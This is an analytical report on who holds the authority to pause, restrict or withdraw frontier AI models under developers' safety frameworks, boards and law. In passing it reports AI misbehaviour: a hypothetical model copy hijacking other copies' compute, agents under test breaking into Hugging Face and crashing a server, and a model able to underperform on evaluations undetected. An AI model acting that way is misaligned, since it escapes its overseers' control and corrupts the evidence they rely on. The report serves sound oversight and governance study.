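# Who triggers protective action when AI risks emerge

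## What a trigger is and why it matters who holds it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies, generally called frontier safety frameworks, on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Each framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and what precautions the developer will take once a model has them. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and the European Union and California have since written related duties into their rules. A framework has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and it matters a good deal who does.

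Suppose an alarm at three in the morning alerts the engineer on duty that a model halfway through training has unexpectedly passed an automated test of its ability to break into computer networks. The test may be faulty. Training will continue unless someone stops it, but halting the run to investigate would leave thousands of chips idle and cost about $200,000. The engineer can see the result but may not have the authority to stop the run. The manager who has that authority is asleep, and the security specialist who could tell whether the result is real has not seen it.

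### Triggers and if-then commitments

The test result is a trigger if the company wrote down in advance that such a result must start a protective action, meaning any step that limits the danger. Most triggers in the frameworks are capability thresholds, which are conditions on what a model can do. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, found in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six contained both kinds of halting condition, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, contained neither.

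These thresholds are based on a kind of promise called an if-then commitment. In Karnofsky's (2024) formula, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if it needs to. According to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), such commitments let companies and governments prepare for dangers that models do not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that commits to tightening security, controlling access and monitoring use in real time if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

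The formula links a condition to a consequence but doesn't specify who checks the condition or who carries out the consequence. Some frameworks are vague about the condition as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to pause development "when necessary" without stating what would make a pause necessary or how the company would carry it out. Whoever is in charge at the time would have to decide both.

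### From the alarm to the restart

Protective action has five steps, from the alarm to the return to normal work. The signal is the first evidence that something may be wrong. The determination is the formal finding that the model has, or has not, met the trigger. The decision is the choice of what to do, and the execution is carrying it out, for example by closing the accounts or stopping the job on the computing cluster. Lifting ends the measure and lets the activity resume.

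Each step can belong to a different person. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) works through an invented case that resembles the night alarm, except that the model is already on sale. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of the model's answers become unrelated to the questions. One copy of the model has been hijacking other copies' traffic to get more computing power. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, describes a real case from June 2026 involving two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

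| Step | Night shutdown imagined by O'Brien and colleagues | Withdrawal of the two Anthropic models, as Perez describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Customers mark answers as unsatisfactory and large clients complain | Someone demonstrates a way round the safeguards |
| Determination | The security team concludes by 5 a.m. that a hack has occurred | The US government cites national security but discloses no specific finding; Anthropic replies that the weakness is narrow and already known |
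| Decision | The leader of the security team orders an emergency shutdown | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals |
| Execution | The security team and incident specialists shut the model down | Anthropic cannot sort users by nationality and withdraws both models from everyone |
| Lifting | The company keeps the model off and cancels further training of it | Access returns in stages, worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trains a filter against the method |

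In the invented case, the chief executive and the head of information security are both asleep, and the team leader can act without them only because the company's playbook allows it. In the real case, the people who made the decision and the people who carried it out worked for different organisations, which changed the outcome. The order concerned only some users, but Anthropic had no more selective way to carry it out, so the withdrawal applied to all users.

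The determination is less clear-cut than the word suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Somebody had to judge that the doubt was large enough to act on.

When nobody decides in time, a default rule determines whether the activity continues or stops. O'Brien and colleagues built a stopping default into their scenario. Once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the system automatically restricts access to a short list of essential users, hours before any human has understood the problem. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading when prices move past a preset level.

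An escalator has the opposite default, since it runs until somebody presses the stop button. Every rider is able and allowed to press it, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button beside them. He died ten days later.

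### The range of protective actions

The choice at three in the morning need not be between carrying on and shutting everything down. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the measures open to a developer into five groups, building on earlier work on deployment safety:

- restrictions on users, from blocking particular people to shutting out everyone except approved customers;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour or on the number of applications that may run on the model;
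- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text that the model can process at once, or limiting how far it can act on its own;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or an end to the model's access to the web and other tools;
- shutdown, which covers withdrawal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and a ban on its return until independent reviewers approve.

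A developer can combine these, for example by keeping a hospital connected while cutting off the general public. It can't do any of this after releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere.

The classification covers models already in use, so it only partly covers the night alarm. Frameworks add measures for earlier stages, mainly the pause, a temporary halt to training, testing, internal use or release. The version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise requires further development to stop when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until the safeguards meet the standard for that level.

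O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures, because severe measures hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. Withdrawing a model also does more damage the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. A company that withdraws a model after a year of sales faces much higher costs, and some of its customers may run services on which lives depend.

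### Advice, decision and veto

People who take part in such a choice can hold three kinds of authority. An adviser gives an opinion that others may ignore. The holder of a decision right makes a choice that others must carry out. The holder of a veto can block or reverse someone else's choice.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the veto with a rocket launch. The controller at each station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, however many colleagues are in favour. The paper describes outside evaluators of AI models as mostly advisers, who can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Workers on the Toyota assembly line, by contrast, all hold a decision right, because any of them may pull a cord that halts production and nobody may punish them for it.

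Two companies could both report that management "has a veto" and mean opposite things. One might mean that a safety officer can block a release, which is a veto over going ahead. The other might mean that a chief executive can overrule an engineer who stopped a run and restart it, which is a veto over stopping.

Authority is also distinct from the technical ability to stop a system. The engineer on duty may have the password that ends a training run but need permission to use it from a board that doesn't have the password. Perez finds the same split in the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence. O'Brien and colleagues had urged every developer to write down who holds the authority to restrict a model, but they put how to divide that authority outside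 the scope of their paper.

Perez tried to measure which is missing in practice, the technical means to stop an AI system or the authority to do so. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and 1,213 cases remained for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. This difference suggests that better technical controls and clearer authority solve different problems. The 80% figure is a poor guide to how often developers act on their own warnings, since a collection of harms will seldom include a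 warning that led to an early halt.

### Who pays for the pause, and who for the harm

A small calculation shows why the holder of the decision matters even when everyone involved is honest and well informed. The numbers are illustrative. Let c be the cost of the pause, $200,000. Let H be the harm if the alarm is true and training continues, $50 million, and let p be the probability that the alarm is true. Pausing costs c whatever the truth is. Carrying on costs p × H on average. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

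p > c/H = $200,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.4%.

This is a low bar. An alarm that is false 249 times out of 250 already breaks even.

The threshold for pausing rises when the person deciding bears the whole cost of the pause but only 5% of the harm. A manager whose budget pays for the idle chips could be in this position if most of the damage would fall on strangers. The manager's share of the harm is $2.5 million, so the threshold becomes $200,000 / $2,500,000, or 8%. When the probability of harm is between 0.4% and 8%, a pause is in everybody's collective interest but not in the manager's. At 2%, for example, the expected harm is $1 million, five times the cost of the pause, but the manager lets the run continue because their share of that harm is only $50,000.

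In general, a decider who bears a share a of the cost and a share b of the harm will pause when p exceeds (a/b) × (c/H). An official who pays nothing for idle chips has a threshold of zero and would halt the run at any alarm. Moving the decision to an outsider may therefore replace too few pauses with too many, unless the outsider is also held accountable for needless pauses. Gentler measures are justified at lower probabilities. A cap on requests that cost $2,000 and averted the same harm would be worth imposing at a probability of 0.004%, which is a reason to let junior staff or an automatic rule impose it.

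The model leaves out the effects of repeated false alarms and irreversible harm. It treats each alarm as the only one, but a company that paused at 0.4% might have hundreds of false alarms for each true one. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alarms as emergencies, so a very low threshold can lead people to ignore a real one. The model also assigns the harm a finite value, as if it could later be repaired. Nobody can recall a stolen model or a pathogen design already in circulation. For such losses, H has no obvious upper limit, and the case for stopping early is stronger than the formula implies.

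The calculation also leaves out reputation. A company may gain trust by being seen to stop, which would lower the real cost of a pause. But it may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which is the effect O'Brien and colleagues stress. The calculation further assumes that the pause averts the harm completely. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 0.8%.

Finally, the formula assumes p is known. Someone has to estimate it, perhaps in the middle of the night from one odd test result, and a person who would rather not pause has a reason to give a low estimate.

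## Who decides that a danger threshold has been reached

OpenAI and Anthropic each judge how dangerous their own models are. Employees choose and run the tests, colleagues interpret the results, and the company announces the finding. Outsiders sometimes contribute evidence, but neither company has given them the right to decide.

### From test scores to a finding

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run a set of automated tests on a model before its release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have the dangerous ability. The tested version, unlike the one customers will get, hardly ever refuses a request. Testers also give it the best available tools and settings, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people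 keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts or an outside assessment. The chair makes the group's final decision. The chief executive, or a person they designate, appoints the chair and members and makes the final decision on how to respond to the group's finding.

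The committee's finding depends on more than a model's score. OpenAI says it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were, so the committee may discount a high score from a flawed test. But discounting a high score does not seem to be enough for a finding of "not crossed". OpenAI mentions that finding only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds. Read literally, this means a model that scored above them would need further research before the committee could clear it, though OpenAI presents the outcomes it describes as examples rather than a complete list.

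Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In a review of the first year under the policy, available on the policy's public page, Anthropic (2026) reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, so a finding can depend on the testers' effort. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

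### "Cannot rule out": the case of Astra

OpenAI calls its highest danger level Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

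On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It did not claim that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The doubt was enough to start protective action. OpenAI tightened the security around Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a system that acts through software tools) and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

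OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that the monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by roughly 20%. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems when it was published. OpenAI had separately halted some training after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, so the Astra finding explains only part of the slowdown.

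In its framework, OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. OpenAI appears to have acted sooner than that promise required, because "cannot rule out" is a weaker condition than "likely".

The standard a company uses can determine whether it acts. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20%. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would do nothing, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5% would start the full set of precautions. OpenAI's framework contains no such percentage, so the people in charge decide how likely a crossing must be before they "cannot rule out" one.

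OpenAI made the formal finding on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

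This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the definition covers "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern only a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine. Somebody had to judge that these were representative. The framework assigns that judgement to the Safety Advisory Group, but neither the August nor the September statement names the group, or any person, as the source of the finding.

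The September post also reported that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions initially reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most of the demanding work took place in the 25 days between the first public doubt and the designation, which itself seems to have changed little.

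### Opus 4.6 and the difficulty of a negative finding

Six months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 and handled it differently. The threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced them.

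On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Both companies were unsure whether their models had reached the threshold, and both acted on that uncertainty, but they started from different presumptions. OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous until it knew more. Anthropic formally found that its model had not crossed the threshold, but added a report on the same kinds of risk that the affirmative case would have covered. Someone who read only the formal findings would have learned that Astra might have crossed the threshold and that Anthropic's model had not, even though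 Anthropic had limited confidence in its answer.

The contrast is partly due to the abilities themselves. Other experts can check a working attack on a browser, but no single demonstration establishes that a model can replace a junior researcher, because that job consists of many different tasks, some of them hard to specify. Anthropic replaced the junior-researcher threshold two weeks later, when it rewrote its policy.

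A model may also test below a danger threshold because it underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, although this evidence comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that cannot hide what it can do. OpenAI's framework suggests, as one response, assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

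### The incentive not to declare

The person who declares that a model has crossed a threshold usually works for the company that will bear the consequences. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its RSP in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, summarises the argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could have received a misleading picture of the risk.

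A committee can be biased against declaring a crossing even if all its members are honest. Suppose it will declare one only if it accepts five separate pieces of evidence, and that it would normally accept each with a probability of 95%. The chance of a positive finding is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If awareness of the consequences of a positive finding makes the members slightly more sceptical each time, so that the probability drops to 85%, the chance falls to about 44%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the effect of a small and perhaps unconscious bias can compound when a finding depends on several judgements.

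The argument is hard to test from outside. A company that looked carefully and found nothing can publish the same statement as one that would rather not know. The Opus 4.6 statement could have come from either, although a company trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to volunteer that its assessment was subjective. There is also testimony about pressure from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports before he left. He wrote that the company was failing to achieve the level of care he thought necessary as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His complaint supports the general argument, but it doesn't establish that anyone withheld a finding.

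Astra is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, since OpenAI did declare its highest danger level. The statement of 7 August is stronger evidence than the designation of 1 September, because OpenAI made it before taking the precautions, when the length of the delay was unknown. By 1 September the company considered its safeguards sufficient, so the designation no longer blocked a release, and a label that marks a model as exceptionally capable may even attract customers. Public attention after the Hugging Face break-in may have helped prompt the August statement, since it would have made silence riskier.

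Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping burdensome commitments. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the same premise supports the opposite reform, which is to keep the burdensome consequence of reaching a threshold and have someone else decide whether it has been reached.

### Changing who decides, or what follows

If an independent body determined whether a threshold had been reached, the decision would not rest with the company that stands to lose from it. Current arrangements fall well short of this. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's abilities only if the company deems it warranted and "when available and feasible". In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are to complement the company's own safety documents, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Since April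 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. These outsiders can contradict a company's finding, but the company still makes the determination. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework".

A fully independent assessor could have the opposite bias and declare too often that a threshold has been reached, like the official who loses nothing when chips sit idle. The assessor would also depend on the developer for access to the model, and a developer that dislikes a finding could make the next assessment harder.

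Under a precautionary presumption, such as the one OpenAI applied to Astra, restrictions apply until the developer decides that it can rule a danger out. The main advantage is that the developer has a reason to pay for tests that could do so. Under the ordinary rule, doubt doesn't trigger restrictions, so a vague test is convenient for the developer. The drawback is that as models improve, every new model may score 100% on a test, which then can't rule anything out. The presumption would eventually apply to all new models and would no longer separate the more dangerous ones from the less dangerous.

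Anthropic chose to reduce the consequences of declaring that a model has reached a danger threshold. Under the RSP of February 2026, when a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the company is committed to pursuing safety goals it has already published, which it describes as "no hard commitments". This gives the company less reason to avoid a declaration, but the declaration also achieves less. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to a more positive view, because they prefer openness about real constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They also point out that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and still justifies a release will not cause the alarm that a pause would. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely the company was to pause under the old policy, which they had already thought unlikely.

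Another option is to use numerical thresholds, which leave a committee less room to dismiss a finding. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

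### Safety cases and the burden of proof

All these remedies keep the basic form of a threshold, in which work continues until somebody establishes a danger. A safety case reverses this by requiring the developer to explain why going ahead is safe enough before work can proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries where failures kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the development of a model as well as its release.

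Under a safety case, missing evidence counts against the developer, because a company that hasn't tested for a dangerous ability has a gap in its argument that the model is safe, whereas under a threshold it would have nothing to declare. Anthropic's affirmative case combined the two approaches. The company had to argue for safety only after it declared that the threshold had been crossed, so it still had an incentive not to declare.

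On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

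Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review a safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives the people who want the run to continue a personal stake in the quality of the argument.

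Giving several reviewers a veto helps only to the extent that they judge independently. If each of three reviewers catches a bad case half the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad case in eight gets through. If each also wrongly blocks one sound case in ten, together they block about 27% of sound cases. In practice the reviewers work for the same company and read the same evidence, and if all three trust the same faulty test, three vetoes give no more protection than one.

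Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great advance if OpenAI carried them out in full, but was not sure they would be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but this wording requires neither. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI's research infrastructure now also requires an approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent. The Insider does not identify who approves these cases, though a chief scientist could hardly read one for every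 experiment.

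## Who inside a company can block or stop a model

When OpenAI or Anthropic finds that a model is dangerous, or cannot rule that out, senior managers usually decide whether work on it continues. Safety staff advise them, and directors have some power to intervene. The companies' published rules cover releases in some detail but are vaguer about who may halt a training run or an internal test.

### Recommendation and decision at OpenAI

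OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

The group makes some decisions itself at earlier stages. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when this is unclear, and a model outside the framework needs no recommendation. But the group cannot veto a release. OpenAI states that management can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster".

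This rule lets the chief executive stop a model without waiting for a committee to meet. It also prevents the group from delaying a launch by withholding its advice. Members serve one-year terms and management decides whether to reappoint them, so those who keep opposing management's launches still depend on it to keep their positions. The framework also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible when a mild measure would work, but it makes a complete halt harder to recommend.

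OpenAI created the group in the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, and gave it the task of maintaining a fast track for emergencies. Under the current version, the group can process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with management. The fast track speeds up the group's advice but does not authorise the chair to act alone, even to halt a run after a test raises an alarm and nobody in management can be reached.

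The 2023 version also provided for safety drills. In 2025, OpenAI gave these lower priority and focused instead on continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Red-teaming can reveal a weak filter, but a drill can also show whether staff know whom to call and what they are allowed to switch off.

This chain of authority may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The April 2025 version was still current in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company.

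In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group's recommendations still inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk. OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it breaches the newer document, but it is unclear whether the cross-reference extends those penalties to the Preparedness Framework's rules on who decides on releases.

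### The board committee's power to hold a release

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review management's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework's 2023 version already gave the board the right to reverse management's decisions.

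The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions on which the state agreed not to object:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
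- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- When its members decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

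If the board can only reverse management's decisions, a release goes ahead unless the directors object in time, whereas a release that needs the committee's approval waits until the committee agrees. The memorandum suggests that approval is required, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell what needs approval. It is also unclear whether the committee could halt a training run. The committee oversees both the development and release of models, but the memorandum expressly mentions only halting releases.

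Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily tolerate. OpenAI has not disclosed when and why the committee used its powers, so it is hard to judge which explanation is right.

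The committee may also lack the capacity to examine what management tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff were dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the last word if they disagree. But in September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the company, so nearly all of them would have been on both sides of a dispute over resources.

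The agreement required OpenAI to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. He joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. His expertise should help the committee question technical claims, but one more part-time member cannot do the work of a staff.

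Another limit is that directors may not hear about problems that arise before a release decision, as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 illustrates. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July, days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The models were still in testing, so no release decision would have brought these events to the directors, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them before the attack.

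### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board learned that a legal power can be hard to use. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's directors exercised their right to dismiss the chief executive, Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned five days after his removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed him, testified that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

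The directors also doubted that they knew enough to oversee the company. Natasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after Altman's return, Piedmont Exedra reported. In testimony quoted by Courthouse News, she said the board did not have "a high degree of confidence" that it was informed and could make informed decisions. Helen Toner, another former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to delay the release.

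Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the directors could not run the company without its employees, who were free to leave and had job offers from Microsoft. Dismissal was also a drastic step for a board that might have wanted only more information or a later launch. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, published the following month, let the directors reverse a single decision without removing the chief executive.

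The crisis was about Altman's candour and leadership, not the danger of a particular model, so it does not prove that employees would revolt over a postponed release. The delays Kolter described suggest that a short postponement is acceptable. A long one could be harder to enforce, particularly as OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and many employees and investors would lose money if it postponed an important product.

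### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and Trust

Anthropic puts an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of its framework, the RSP. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Under the version of the RSP in force until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

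A joint decision gives the officer and the chief executive each a veto if neither can proceed without the other, but the chief executive ran the company that employed the officer and would have had much more influence in a dispute. The duty to inform the board and the Trust gave them a chance to object but did not require their approval.

The Trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who can choose members of its board, eventually a majority. Version 3.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 29 April 2026, strengthened the Trust's supervision by giving it a role in outside reviews of the company's risk reports and requiring Anthropic to brief it regularly. Candid briefings address the problem McCauley described, because overseers who hear about a model only at its launch have little time to question it.

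These additions make the Trust better informed but do not give it an express right to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee has. The Trust could appoint directors who favour caution, but this would be a clumsy response to a single model because it takes time and affects the whole company. On the other hand, the trustees do not sit on the board of the company they supervise, whereas nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the company's board in September 2026.

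Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made explicit that the company may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the RSP does not require it. This provision keeps management free to pause development but does not specify who could order a pause against management's wishes. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, mainly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

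### Authority at five other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, also published frameworks that describe their internal decisions. The table summarises editions from 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

| Developer and edition | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can veto | Is a person named? | If nobody decides |
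|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not specified | No, only councils | General release of a model that has reached a threshold waits |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not specified | No | Release waits for approval |
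| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified | No, only roles | Not specified; the company "may" shut a system down |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and recommend its release | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board has general oversight but no specific veto | No, only titles | Release waits for approval |
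| G42, February 2025 | Not specified | A governance board of four senior officers reviews risk assessments and escalations | Not specified | No, only titles | Not specified |

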